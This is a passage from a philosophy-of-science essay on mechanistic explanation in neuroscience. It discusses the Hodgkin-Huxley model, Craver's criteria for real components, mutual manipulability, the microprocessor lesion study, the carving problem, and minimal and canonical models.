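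The enzyme experiment gives Pence a better argument. In the model, activation and inactivation are separate processes, so it should be possible to remove one and keep the other, and Armstrong, Bezanilla and Rojas did so. Inactivation also depends directly on voltage in the model, which turned out to be wrong. The part that blocks the channel has little voltage sensitivity of its own and depends mostly on the channel's other parts having moved. Researchers treated this as an error in the model, which would have made no sense if *h* had been an uninterpreted constant.

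Pence ends by suggesting that the two sides mean different things by "action potential". In a thin sense, it is the voltage spike that physiologists had recorded since the nineteenth century, which Hodgkin and Huxley explained. In a thick sense, it includes the molecular processes that make up the spike, and Hodgkin and Huxley had only a sketch of those.

### The whole membrane

Levy thinks that leaving out the molecules was an achievement. On his reading, the model rests on a simple picture of a membrane with a large number of gates. Each gate is either open or closed, lets through one kind of ion, and switches at random, with a probability that depends on voltage but not on neighbouring gates. The membrane's total conductance is the sum of the conductances of its open gates.

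This explains how jerky molecules produce a smooth impulse. If there are *N* gates and each is open with probability *p*, the number open will typically stray from its average by a fraction

*√((1 − p) / (Np))*

For *p* = 0.36 and a hundred gates, the relative fluctuation is 13 per cent, and the current would fluctuate visibly. For a million gates, it is about a tenth of one per cent. The calculation does not depend on what the gates are made of.

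Levy says Hodgkin and Huxley had two pieces of evidence for such a picture. They had first supposed that a negatively charged carrier took each sodium ion across the membrane. Raising the voltage would then first drive the carriers inwards and produce a large outward current, but they found no sign of one. They also found that warming the fibre greatly speeds up the rise of the sodium conductance but has much less effect on its maximum, as one would expect if heat makes gates move faster without adding any. On Levy's account, the picture still needed recordings from single channels, which didn't depend on knowing the structure of the protein.

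However, neither of the early findings shows that a gate must be fully open or fully shut, and the equations would be just as accurate if every site opened and closed gradually. So in 1952 the discrete gates were at best a how-plausibly model that happened to be true. Levy also goes too far in saying that the model was not aimed at the molecular mechanism at all. Pence notes that Huxley presented the equations in his Nobel lecture as a first approximation, with the molecular mechanism still to be found.

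Woodward argues, in the chapter on explanation in neurobiology, that the equations explain the impulse because they let us work out how it would change if the conductances or concentrations were different, even though they don't explain why channels open. This seems right, and a mechanist can accept it. Sodium ions, potassium ions and a membrane with changing conductances are real components of a nerve fibre, and the total current equation describes how they act together. The model therefore gives a constitutive explanation of the spike that goes down one level, but its equations for *n*, *m* and *h* only describe the change in conductance. Machamer, Darden and Craver allow an explanation to stop at whatever a field finds unproblematic. In 1952 everyone still found it problematic that a membrane could change its permeability in a thousandth of a second, which may be why Hodgkin and Huxley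 sounded so dissatisfied.

### Which parts match, and whether a late match counts

| In the model | In the nerve | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance *C* | The fatty membrane, which stores charge | Well, though the model makes it a perfect capacitor |
| Balance points *V_Na*, *V_K* | Differences in concentration across the membrane | Well |
| Maximum conductances *G_Na*, *G_K* | The number of channels times the conductance of one open channel | Well, though nobody could count channels in 1952 |
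| Leak *G_L* | Several minor routes for ions | Coarsely |
| *n*⁴ | Four voltage-sensing parts of the potassium channel | The number is right, but the parts don't travel from one side of the membrane to the other |
| *m*³ | Voltage-sensing parts of the sodium channel | There are four, not three |
| *h* | The part of the sodium channel that blocks it | A real part with the wrong dependence on voltage |

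The lower rows are disputed. Craver concedes in a footnote that aspects of these equations turned out to correspond to features of channels, but calls the match imperfect and "merely fortuitous". He has a strong case for the number four. Hodgkin and Huxley stopped at the fourth power to keep the equations simple, and with a modern computer they might well have used the sixth and been wrong about the channel. In 1960 Cole and John Moore started from a much more negative voltage, which lengthens the delay before the potassium current rises, and needed *n*²⁵ to fit the current, although no channel has 25 gating parts.

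The sodium exponent is harder to dismiss. In 2002 Baron Chanda and Bezanilla attached fluorescent labels to the channel's four sensors and found that three move quickly and the fourth more slowly. Other experiments have tied the slow one to inactivation. So three parts may matter most for opening after all, and a fourth for *h*. But Hodgkin and Huxley had no way of knowing this, and the slow sensor isn't the part that blocks the channel.

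Such a match doesn't make the 1952 fit evidence for the particles, since rival equations would probably have fitted equally well. But the 3M criteria concern whether variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, regardless of when anyone discovered this. By that standard, *n* had a counterpart in 1952, as it does now, and the equations explain more than Hodgkin and Huxley could justifiably claim at the time. However, the equations have the wrong dependence of *h* on voltage, which has always failed clause (b).

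Hodgkin and Huxley reached one of their conclusions about the molecules through basic physics, not through luck or the fit. The sodium conductance can grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every 4 mV. If it depended on a single electronic charge crossing the membrane, the same growth would take about 25 mV. They inferred that something in the membrane moves as if it had about six charges, and that its movement must produce a small current, no more than a few per cent of the sodium current, or they would have noticed it. Levy calls the estimate of six accurate, but later measurements gave about twelve. Armstrong and Bezanilla did detect the small current in 1973, more than a decade before anyone had sequenced a channel.

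## How can a real component be told from a fictional one?

Physiologists came to accept ion channels as real parts of a nerve cell, but not the particles that Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined moving in its membrane. Craver draws on this history to propose five criteria that real components satisfy. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, and he thinks no clear threshold of evidence determines when a researcher may call a conjectured part real.

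### Five criteria

A real component has a *stable cluster of properties*. Sodium channels, for example, have much the same structure and sensitivity to voltage from cell to cell. The criterion rules out anything known only by the effect it is supposed to explain, such as the "dormitive virtue" that a doctor in a Molière play cites to explain why opium puts people to sleep. But it can also admit fictional components and exclude real ones. The five bright stars of Cassiopeia have kept their W shape throughout recorded history, although they lie at very different distances from Earth and have almost no effect on one another. An enzyme and the molecule it binds may stay together for less than a thousandth of a second, yet the pair is a real component of many mechanisms.

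A component should also be *robust*, meaning that researchers can detect it by methods that rely on different causes and theories. Sodium channels qualify, because biochemists and physiologists have studied them by quite different methods. Craver cites an adage that all techniques stink, but "they stink in different ways". Suppose each of three methods has a one in ten chance of showing a part that isn't there. All three will be wrong only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but about one time in ten if the errors come from a shared step.

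Microbiologists had trouble telling whether mesosomes were real. From the 1950s onwards, many laboratories saw these pouches in the membranes of bacteria in electron micrographs, and some researchers proposed functions for them. The pouches turned out to come mostly from the chemicals used to prepare the cells, and they were largely missing when researchers froze the cells quickly instead.

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a more practical test, saying of subatomic particles that "if you can spray them then they are real". Craver accordingly requires that people can *use a component to change other things*. For instance, an experimenter can open sodium channels to change a cell's voltage and so open its potassium channels. A falling barometer fails this test as a component of a storm. However, people can succeed in changing something while being wrong about what they are using. People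 who drained marshes to get rid of "bad air" (in Italian, *mala aria*) did prevent malaria, but they did so by depriving mosquitoes of breeding places.

Components must exist *under the conditions relevant to the explanation*. Clumps of amyloid protein may belong in an explanation of Alzheimer's disease, but not in an explanation of how healthy people remember. This rules out parts that appear only in contrived experiments, unless the experiment itself is the thing to be explained. But people may wrongly reject a part because it seems implausible to them. Many doctors doubted that bacteria could cause stomach ulcers because they thought nothing could live in so much acid. *Helicobacter pylori* survives there by making ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

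The last criterion is *relevance to the phenomenon*. A nerve cell's DNA meets the other four, but it plays no part in the few milliseconds of an action potential. Without a test for relevance, an explanation of the action potential could include everything in the cell.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver's test for relevance is *mutual manipulability*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, something is a component of the mechanism for what a system does if:

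1. it is located within the system;
2. some ideal intervention on what it does changes what the system does;
3. some ideal intervention on what the system does changes what it does.

For the action potential, an experimenter can block the sodium channels and see that the voltage no longer rises, which meets the second condition. To meet the third, the experimenter can inject current to make the cell fire and see that the channels open.

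The knee jerk shows why both directions matter. The patient's heart keeps the nerves alive, and the patient's brain registers the doctor's tap, but neither is part of the reflex.

| | Does a tap on the tendon change it? | Does changing it alter the kick? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of the sensory neuron | Yes | Yes |
| Heartbeat | Hardly | Yes, if it stops |
| Feeling of the tap | Yes | No |

In the knee-jerk reflex, the heartbeat is a background condition and the feeling in the leg is a by-product. A person whose spinal cord is cut well above the reflex circuit can still kick without feeling it.

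Passing the test is meant to be enough to show that a component is relevant, but a relevant component can still fail it. For example, both of a healthy donor's kidneys clean the blood, yet removing one barely changes the donor's blood because the other kidney then does more work.

The third condition has caused the most trouble. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can make Woodward's kind of intervention on a whole to see what happens to its parts. Suppose three pupils score 4, 6 and 8 in a test, for an average of 6. A teacher can raise the average only by directly changing at least one mark, and the higher average doesn't then cause the higher marks. Philosophers call an intervention like this "fat-handed" because it changes several relevant variables at once.

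Relaxing the requirement threatens to make the third condition trivial, as Franklin-Hall points out in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, because one can always change the whole by changing the part in question. For example, a doctor could abolish the knee jerk by stopping the patient's heart. This would change both the reflex and the heart, so the heart would meet the condition.

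Craver's way out was to treat an "intervention on the whole" as setting the system's inputs. In 2021 he, Glennan and Mark Povich built a revised account on a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they separate what makes a part relevant from how experimenters find out that it is. A part is relevant if what it does lies *causally between* the system's input and its output. Experimenters can then test two ordinary causal claims. They can tap the tendon and record from the neuron to test whether the input affects the neuron, and cut the nerve and watch the leg to test whether the neuron affects the output. The tap, the firing and the kick are separate events that happen one after another, so ideal interventions are possible and no whole has to act on its own parts.

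This repair is good but has two limits. First, it works best when a phenomenon has a clear start and finish, as a reflex does. Someone explaining how the body keeps a steady temperature has to decide what counts as the input. Second, passing the two tests separately isn't quite enough. An impulse warms a nerve very slightly, and warming a nerve by several degrees makes it conduct faster, but the tap doesn't make the leg kick by warming the nerve. Experimenters have to check that the change the input makes to a part is the same change that affects the output.

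In 2017, Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini instead treated the difficulty as evidence. They argue that if nobody can find a way to change the whole without changing certain parts, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole.

### A chip with a known answer

Tests like these are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the 6502's silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors, producing a reconstruction accurate enough to simulate the chip running real games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours, and simulated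 ten seconds of each game without any player input.

Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the transistors, forcing each one in turn to stay on and checking whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
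| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist who found 186 cells that were each necessary for only one behaviour might call some of them Donkey Kong cells. The transistors make up general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that all programs can use. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying. The chip still adds 2 + 1 correctly, because 10 + 01 = 11 in binary needs no carrying. But 3 + 1 is 11 + 01, and without carrying the chip gets 10, which is 2 instead of 4. If one game needs only the first sum while it starts up, and another needs the second, the broken transistor will seem specific to the second game.

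Any of the 186 transistors would meet all five of Craver's criteria. It has stable properties, and people can see it and measure its voltage. It switches other transistors, and it is there whenever the chip runs. Running the game turns it on and off, and the game fails if it breaks. So a component can be real and relevant even though the role a researcher gives it is fictional. By the 3M criteria, a model with a "Donkey Kong transistor" would include a real part but misdescribe its relations.

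The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter are no easier to interpret. Some may carry out instructions that none of the games uses before showing its first picture. Others may already be on at the crucial moments, so forcing them on would change nothing.

Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods, and most of them turned up patterns much like those in brains:

- *Wiring.* An algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections, as researchers do with neurons. It picked out some real differences in role, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
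- *Tuning.* Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a particular brightness. The five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct connection with brightness.
- *Rhythms.* The average activity of each region had its own oscillations, which were side effects of the computation.
- *Granger causality.* This method tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
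- *Dimensionality reduction.* An algorithm summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals. Some closely matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but they gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an adder. None of the methods led to that explanation. *A dynamical perspective* describes a similar problem in single-cell biology, where researchers have many measurements of gene activity but often lack a satisfying account of the networks that produce it.

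How much this counts against the methods depends partly on the choice of behaviours. Starting up a game uses many circuits at once, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from breaking transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, though they can rarely be sure they have succeeded. Brains also differ from chips, for example in having far more cell types. But most of these differences make brains harder to understand, so it would be odd to trust a method on a brain after it had failed on a chip.

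### Too many real parts

Jonas and Kording broke single transistors, but an engineer's explanation is mostly about registers and adders, which consist of many transistors. To explain at that level, someone has to decide which transistors to group together. Franklin-Hall calls this the *carving problem* and argues that mechanists have never solved it.

Franklin-Hall's example is a neuron that releases chemical transmitters at one end when it meets transmitters at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels that open, ions that rush in, a change of voltage that spreads along the cell, and small sacs that empty their contents at the far end. One could instead divide the neuron into four big chunks along its length and say that transmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases transmitters. Every statement in this account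 is true, and every relation it describes is causal. Yet Franklin-Hall thinks that it plainly isn't a good explanation and that mechanists can't say why.

Quarter-neurons do well on Craver's criteria. Several kinds of instrument can detect their properties. No instrument detects a part's boundaries, because a micrograph shows only how dense the material is at each point, and a scientist has to draw the boundaries. Experimenters can manipulate one quarter to change the next, and quarter-neurons occur in healthy animals. They pass the mutual manipulability test and would pass its 2021 revision, since each quarter lies causally between the input and the output.

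Franklin-Hall found only stability promising as a test, and she tries three versions of it. The first requires a component to have some stable properties, but a quarter-neuron has them. The second requires components to be the most stable parts available. Biologists would then have to give up proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and explain everything by basic physics. The third, a compromise, requires a part's relevant properties to last at least as long as the behaviour they help to explain. A channel, for example, must still open at every temperature at which the neuron works. But a quarter-neuron also keeps its ability to pass on the signal for as long as the neuron works, so it passes this test too.

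She also rejects the suggestion that the right parts are whichever ones scientists in the field accept. That would be like defining a species as any group of organisms that taxonomists call a species, which doesn't explain why they are right to do so.

Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons are real parts, though badly chosen. Her argument therefore doesn't show that Craver's criteria fail to exclude things that don't exist, which is one of theTASKS he gave them. It does show that the criteria can't identify the best way to divide a mechanism into real parts. A model with quarter-neurons would even meet the 3M criteria, as a very coarse account of a signal travelling from one end of a cell to the other.

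### Joints and interests

The usual answer comes from Herbert Simon, who observed in the 1960s that many systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that they consist of clusters whose members affect one another more strongly than they affect anything outside. On this view, the clusters are the parts, and algorithms can now find them in a network.

Simon used a parable to explain why living things should have fairly separate parts. Two watchmakers make watches with 1,000 pieces, and whenever the telephone rings, whatever they are holding falls apart. Suppose the chance of a call is 1 per cent as they add each piece. A watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go will finish about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000). One who first builds stable units of ten pieces will complete a unit nine times in ten, and loses only a little work when the telephone rings. Evolution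 should likewise favour organisms built from such parts, because damage to one part need not ruin the rest.

Near-decomposability counts against quarter-neurons because they have no natural boundaries. Most of what happens in a quarter of a long nerve fibre involves other things in the same quarter, so the quarters are clusters of a sort, but the interactions across each cut are no weaker than those a millimetre to either side. A channel protein does have a natural boundary, because strong chemical bonds join its atoms to each other while much weaker forces hold them to the surrounding membrane.

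But biologists don't always draw a mechanism's boundaries where the interactions are weakest. *Models, Mechanisms, and Coherence*, by Colombo, Hartmann and van Iersel, quotes a 2009 paper by Craver. In it, he accepts that some things outside the mechanism of the action potential, as biologists usually describe it, have causal ties to it as strong as those among its components. He concludes that "the boundaries of a mechanism depend on our choice" of phenomenon, and on how we describe it.

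Craver's view still limits what counts as a component. A physiologist interested in blood pressure and another interested in the concentration of the blood will pick out different features of the kidney, but their interests don't determine whether a given feature affects blood pressure. The phenomenon they study also has to exist, and they may have to redescribe it as they learn more about the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mixture of interests and facts *perspectival realism* and treats it as close to a default view among mechanists. Within this view, Bechtel gives more weight to what scientists can understand, while Glennan has put more trust in stable arrangements in the world.

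Quarter-neurons are relevant to transmitter release, so choosing that phenomenon doesn't by itself rule them out. The mechanists' better argument is that dividing a system at its natural joints gives simpler generalisations, because fewer variables matter where one part meets the next. For example, someone who knows about sodium channels can work out what pufferfish poison will do to a nerve, and what will happen if the fluid outside has less sodium, while someone who knows only about quarter-neurons has to test each case.

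The best way to divide a neuron into parts still depends on the question. When a patient has a numb little finger, neurologists stimulate the nerve at several places along the arm and time the impulse over each stretch. If the impulse normally covers the 10 centimetres around the elbow in 2 milliseconds and now takes 4, the damage is probably there. These stretches are arbitrary, much like Franklin-Hall's quarters, but they are more useful for finding an injury than a list of channels. So there may be no single correct division of a neuron, but some divisions are better than others for a given question, and people can be wrong about which are better.

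### Coherence without realism

Mechanists generally assume *scientific realism*, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe directly, and that we are justified in believing them. Colombo and colleagues argue that mechanistic explanation doesn't need this assumption. In their account, modellers *define* a mechanism's parts and activities rather than discovering them, and needn't believe that all of them exist. A good model has to fit the evidence, help people predict and control the phenomenon, and cohere with what scientists already accept. A "how-actually" model is then just the best-confirmed model of its time, as long as its support is strong enough.

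An obvious objection is that this admits any model that works, even Craver's imaginary Swiss-cheese model of the action potential. Colombo and colleagues reply that coherence is enough to exclude that model, because it would conflict with everything biologists know about membranes. Hodgkin and Huxley's particles did fit the accepted physics of ions and membranes, so in this view they were legitimate even though they matched nothing in the nerve.

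Realists can also appeal to experiments, since a scientist who blocks an ion channel and stops a nerve impulse seems to have done more than define something. Colombo and colleagues answer that experimenters need a theory to tell them what their apparatus has changed, and that they judge an experiment partly by whether its result coheres with others. An intervention can also succeed when the theory behind it is wrong, as when people drained marshes to get rid of bad air and reduced malaria.

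Nor, they argue, does coherence show that a theory is true. A raffle with 100 tickets gives a simple illustration. One measure of how well two statements hang together is

*P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))*

which is greater than 1 if each makes the other more likely. Take "the winning number is 17" and "the winning number is a prime between 14 and 18". Each has a probability of 0.01, and so do both together, so the measure is 100. For "the number is above 10" and "the number is below 91", it is 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.99. The first pair is far more coherent, but it has a 1 per cent chance of being true, against 80 per cent for the second.

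This is awkward both for a realist who relies on coherence as evidence and for anyone who makes coherence a main test of a good explanation. Watson's proposal that amino acids drop into holes in RNA cohered well with what biochemists knew in 1954. It seems better to say that the proposal was reasonable to accept but never explained anything, since cells were making proteins without any such holes. Colombo and colleagues could say instead that it was a reasonable explanation then and later stopped being one. Their account describes well when scientists may use a model, but the 3M criteria concern whether the parts in the model exist.

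Colombo and colleagues offer two further reasons to prefer their view. First, Craver admits that boundaries depend on our interests. Second, scientists explain *types* of mechanism, and nature may not determine which mechanisms are of the same type. Even a single neuron can produce impulses of different heights and widths, and whether they all have the same mechanism depends on how much detail we use to describe it.

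Neither reason makes the parts less real. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that people decide which water to call the North Sea, but they don't decide how large an area that water covers. Colombo and colleagues accept in a note that a realist could treat boundaries as conventions in this way, but ask what the realist gains by also believing that the parts are real.

Realism gives us a reason to expect independent methods to agree. If sodium channels exist, it is unsurprising that chemists can purify what physiologists record from, whereas if a channel is only a useful definition, the agreement is luck. Colombo and colleagues would point to history, in which scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced their best one. That is a good reason for caution about exactly how a channel's voltage sensor moves, but a weaker reason to doubt that channels exist. In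 1986 a Japanese group made RNA from the gene for a rat's sodium channel and injected it into frog eggs, which began to produce sodium currents.

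## How much detail may an explanatory model leave out?

A model can have real parts and still leave out most of a mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, for example, omit the structure of ion channels. Several critics think Kaplan and Craver believe that more detail always makes a better explanation, and so must regard every such omission as a defect.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, gave the name "More Details the Better" to a view found in Kaplan's work and in Craver's scale from sketches to complete descriptions. Kaplan wrote in 2011 that "the more accurate and detailed the model is", the better it explains, other things being equal. He accepted incomplete models, but the only reasons he gave for leaving something out were that nobody knew it yet or that it would make the calculations too hard. The 3M criteria themselves don't imply that more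 detail is better, and Kaplan said that a single variable with a counterpart in the mechanism could be enough.

Craver denies holding this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that he has long acknowledged that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for good practical reasons. This reply doesn't quite answer the charge, because it suggests that someone with unlimited time and computing power should omit nothing. Craver's 2007 book contains a better answer. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote a passage from it in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, which requires a good constitutive explanation to describe "all and only" the relevant components, activities and organisation. The word "only" excludes irrelevant detail, but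 we still need a way to tell which details are relevant, just as Franklin-Hall wanted a way to tell good divisions into parts from bad ones.

### Contrast normalisation

Chirimuuta's first counterexample comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple cells" there, which respond strongly to a bar of light at a particular place and angle. They proposed that a simple cell adds up signals from relay cells in the thalamus whose receptive fields lie in a row. If so, researchers should be able to predict its response to any picture from its responses to small spots of light. But when a horizontal bar is laid across the vertical bar that a cell prefers, the cell fires much less than it does to the vertical bar alone, even though, on Hubel and Wiesel's account, its input from the thalamus should be the same.

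In 1992 David Heeger proposed that neighbouring cells also inhibit one another, so that each cell's excitation is in effect divided by the activity around it:

*R = E / (σ² + ΣE)*

*R* is the cell's response, *E* is its own excitation, and *ΣE* is the total for the local population, including the cell itself. The constant *σ²* sets the contrast at which the response levels off. If *σ²* is 10 and a vertical bar excites one cell by 40 and no others, that cell's response is 40/50, or 0.8. If a horizontal bar is added and excites a neighbour by 40, the first cell's response falls to 40/90, or about 0.44, although its own excitation hasn't changed.

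Division also preserves a cell's preference for one angle when the contrast changes. Suppose a bar excites one cell by 40 and another, which prefers a different angle, by 10. After division, their responses are 0.67 and 0.17. If a brighter bar quadruples both excitations, the responses become 0.76 and 0.19, so the first cell still responds four times as strongly as the second. If each cell had a ceiling of 40 instead, both would reach it and the difference would disappear.

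This model is a sketch by mechanists' standards, because *ΣE* represents inhibition without specifying how it works. In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed that inhibition works by making the cell's membrane leakier, and they derived the equation from a fairly realistic model of the membrane. But blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA in V1 did not abolish the effect of the second bar, which counts against their proposal.

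By 2012 Carandini and Heeger had changed their approach. Researchers had found normalisation in the retina, hearing, attention and invertebrates' sense of smell, and different circuits seemed to produce it. Carandini and Heeger called it a *canonical neural computation*, an operation the brain performs in many places by various means. They thought the reason it is so widespread "has to do with computation, not mechanism". Describing one circuit in detail would not help explain why the others do the same thing.

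Chirimuuta develops this into what she calls *efficient coding explanation*. Natural images are repetitive, and a patch of high contrast tends to excite many cells at once, so their signals overlap. Horace Barlow suggested in 1961 that early vision reduces this repetition. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalisation makes the responses of neurons in early vision and hearing more independent, because dividing by the total removes much of what the responses share.

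Whether this makes normalisation the best code depends on the environment. Bucher and Brandenburger (2022), in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, proved that, when noise is low, normalisation is efficient if and only if the stimuli follow one family of distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. We can use their theorem to answer a what-if question without referring to a circuit. If the environment had different statistics, some other code would be better.

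### The shape of a receptive field

The normalisation equation at least has a term for a cell's neighbours. Chirimuuta's second example, the Gabor model, has no term for any part of the brain. It describes a simple cell's receptive field as a wave inside a bell curve. Along a line across the preferred bar, one version is

*g(x) = K e^(−x²/2a²) cos(2πUx)*

where *g(x)* is the weight that light carries at distance *x* from the middle, *K* sets the overall strength, *a* is the width of the bell curve, and *U* is the number of waves per degree of the visual field. The weight is positive in a central strip and negative on either side. Like Rodieck's formula for retinal cells, the model fits the data fairly well and is phenomenal by the 3M criteria.

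Chirimuuta argues that it nevertheless helps explain *why* simple cells have receptive fields of this shape. A cell that responds to a small region can locate a pattern precisely, but can't distinguish finely between wide and narrow stripes. If *Δx* is the cell's uncertainty about position and *Δu* its uncertainty about stripes per degree, then

*Δx × Δu ≥ 1/4π*

The physicist Dennis Gabor showed in 1946 that functions of this form reach the minimum. Strictly, it takes a pair of them, a quarter of a wave out of step. With *a* = 0.5 degrees, *Δx* is about 0.35 degrees and *Δu* is about 0.23 stripes per degree, so their product is about 0.08, or 1/4π. Halving *a* halves *Δx* and doubles *Δu*. In 1985 John Daugman proposed that simple cells have such fields because they efficiently encode both kinds of information. If V1 had no use for information about stripes, we would expect its fields to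 be good only at locating things.

So the model helps explain why the cells have this design rather than another, whereas a circuit diagram would show how they come to respond as they do. Chirimuuta compares this difference to the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. In Siegel and Craver's terms, efficient coding gives an etiological explanation, and Craver's version of 3M doesn't apply to it. Chirimuuta anticipates this reply and says that her target is Kaplan. Her example is a good objection to his claim that all explanatory models in computational neuroscience are mechanistic.

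An efficient coding explanation needs more support than a match between real and optimal receptive fields, since the match could be an accident. Chirimuuta leaves open whether evolution, development or recent experience tuned the cells, and says that an efficient coding explanation doesn't have to identify the process. But without evidence that some such process favoured efficiency, we have only a how-possibly explanation. The evidence for normalisation is better. Martin Wainwright and colleagues showed in 2001 that the way early vision reduces repetition depends on the statistics of images, and that it can change over short periods as the visual system adapts.

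### Naming the function

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that one can explain a mental capacity by naming the mathematical function the brain computes, even if nobody knows how the brain computes it. She calls this *function-theoretic explanation*. One of her examples is reaching for things. Suppose your hand is 20 centimetres to the right of your nose and 10 in front of it, and a cup is 35 to the right and 30 in front. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives (15, 20), so your hand has to travel 25 centimetres. If the brain computes this subtraction, Egan thinks we have learned something important about how people reach cups, because we already understand subtraction and can see why its result would take the hand to the right place.

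This explains why the computation suits the task. It doesn't show how the brain gets the answer, which the brain could also look up in a table of every pair of positions. But theories of reaching usually do more than name a function. They propose that the brain separately estimates where the hand and the target are. If so, a prism that makes only the hand appear 5 centimetres too far to the left should make the reach end about 5 centimetres too far to the right. The estimates would then be components, and 3M would apply to them.

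### One model for many neurons

Ross's counterexample starts with an experiment Hodgkin published in 1948. He passed steady currents into nerve fibres from crabs and found that the fibres fell into classes. *Class I* fibres could fire very slowly, and sped up smoothly as he increased the current. *Class II* fibres needed more current, started abruptly at a higher rate, and sped up very little. Neuroscientists have since found Class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their molecules. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel.

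In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell found an equation that captures what Class I cells have in common:

*dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r*

Here *θ* is the cell's position on a circle, and each lap is one spike. The input *r* is zero at the threshold for continuous firing. If *r* is negative, *θ* settles at a resting point. If *r* is positive, it keeps going round. Substituting *x* = tan(*θ*/2) turns the equation into

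*dx/dt = x² + r*

from which one can calculate that a lap takes *π/√r*. With *r* = 0.01, the cell fires once every 31 units of time, and with *r* = 0.04 once every 16. As *r* approaches zero, so does the firing rate, which is the mark of Class I.

Ross describes how mathematicians derive this equation from a detailed model of a neuron. They first group the model's variables by speed and effect. The variables that drive the upstroke of the spike change fastest, so they are treated as if they had already reached the values they are approaching, which is strictly false but nearly true. The simplified model has two variables, one for voltage and one for recovery. The mathematicians then look at how the model passes from rest to firing. In every Class I model, a resting state and a threshold state move together, merge and vanish, leaving a closed loop that the cell's state travels round each time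 the cell fires. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that any model with this transition, called a *saddle-node on an invariant circle*, can be converted into their equation.

Just above the threshold, the cell spends nearly all its time in a slow stretch of the loop where the two states used to be. Its speed there is lowest at one point and rises roughly with the square of the distance from that point, whatever channels the cell has. The equation is therefore most useful near the threshold. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich note in *Canonical models in mathematical neuroscience* that most such models describe families of neural systems near the boundary between rest and repeated firing. Far above the boundary, the cell no longer spends most of its time in the slow stretch, and the differences between cells matter more.

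Ross grants that the equation on its own might only describe Class I firing. In her view, the explanation also includes the steps that lead to the equation from many different models, because those steps show which differences between the cells don't matter. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Robert Batterman between asking why one neuron fires as it does and asking why many different neurons fire alike. Kaplan and Craver had written that noting similar patterns in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". Ross replies that in this case the similarity is the phenomenon to be explained.

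She also argues that the equation fails 3M, since *θ* represents the state of the whole cell and *r* an input from outside. That is true of the equation alone, but applying the theorem to a crab neuron requires knowing that the neuron makes the right kind of transition, which depends on how its inward and outward currents balance near the threshold. This balance is a feature of the cell's organisation, and clause (a) allows variables to correspond to organisational features. The explanation as a whole therefore depends on facts about mechanisms, although the proof that connects them isn't a causal relation and has nothing to map onto.

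### Completeness relative to a contrast

Craver and Kaplan answered their critics in 2020. Their main idea, as Krickel, de Bruin and Douw summarise it in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, is that an explanation's completeness can be judged only relative to a contrast. Someone who asks why a neuron fired may want to know why it fired rather than stayed silent, or why it fired now rather than later. A complete explanation includes all and only the factors relevant to the stated contrast. Adding detail therefore improves an explanation only if the detail is relevant to that contrast.

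Suppose we want to know why one neuron's impulse peaks at 30 mV when a similar neuron's peaks at 40. At the peak the voltage is momentarily steady, so in a small patch of membrane the sodium current flowing in must equal the potassium current flowing out. If we ignore the small leak current, the peak voltage is

*V = (g_Na E_Na + g_K E_K) / (g_Na + g_K)*

where each *g* is a conductance at that moment and each *E* is an ion's balance point. Let the balance points be +55 mV for sodium and −75 mV for potassium in both cells. The impulse peaks at 30 mV if the sodium conductance is 4.2 times the potassium conductance, and at 40 mV if it is 7.7 times. The explanation is that the ratio is 4.2 in the first cell rather than 7.7.

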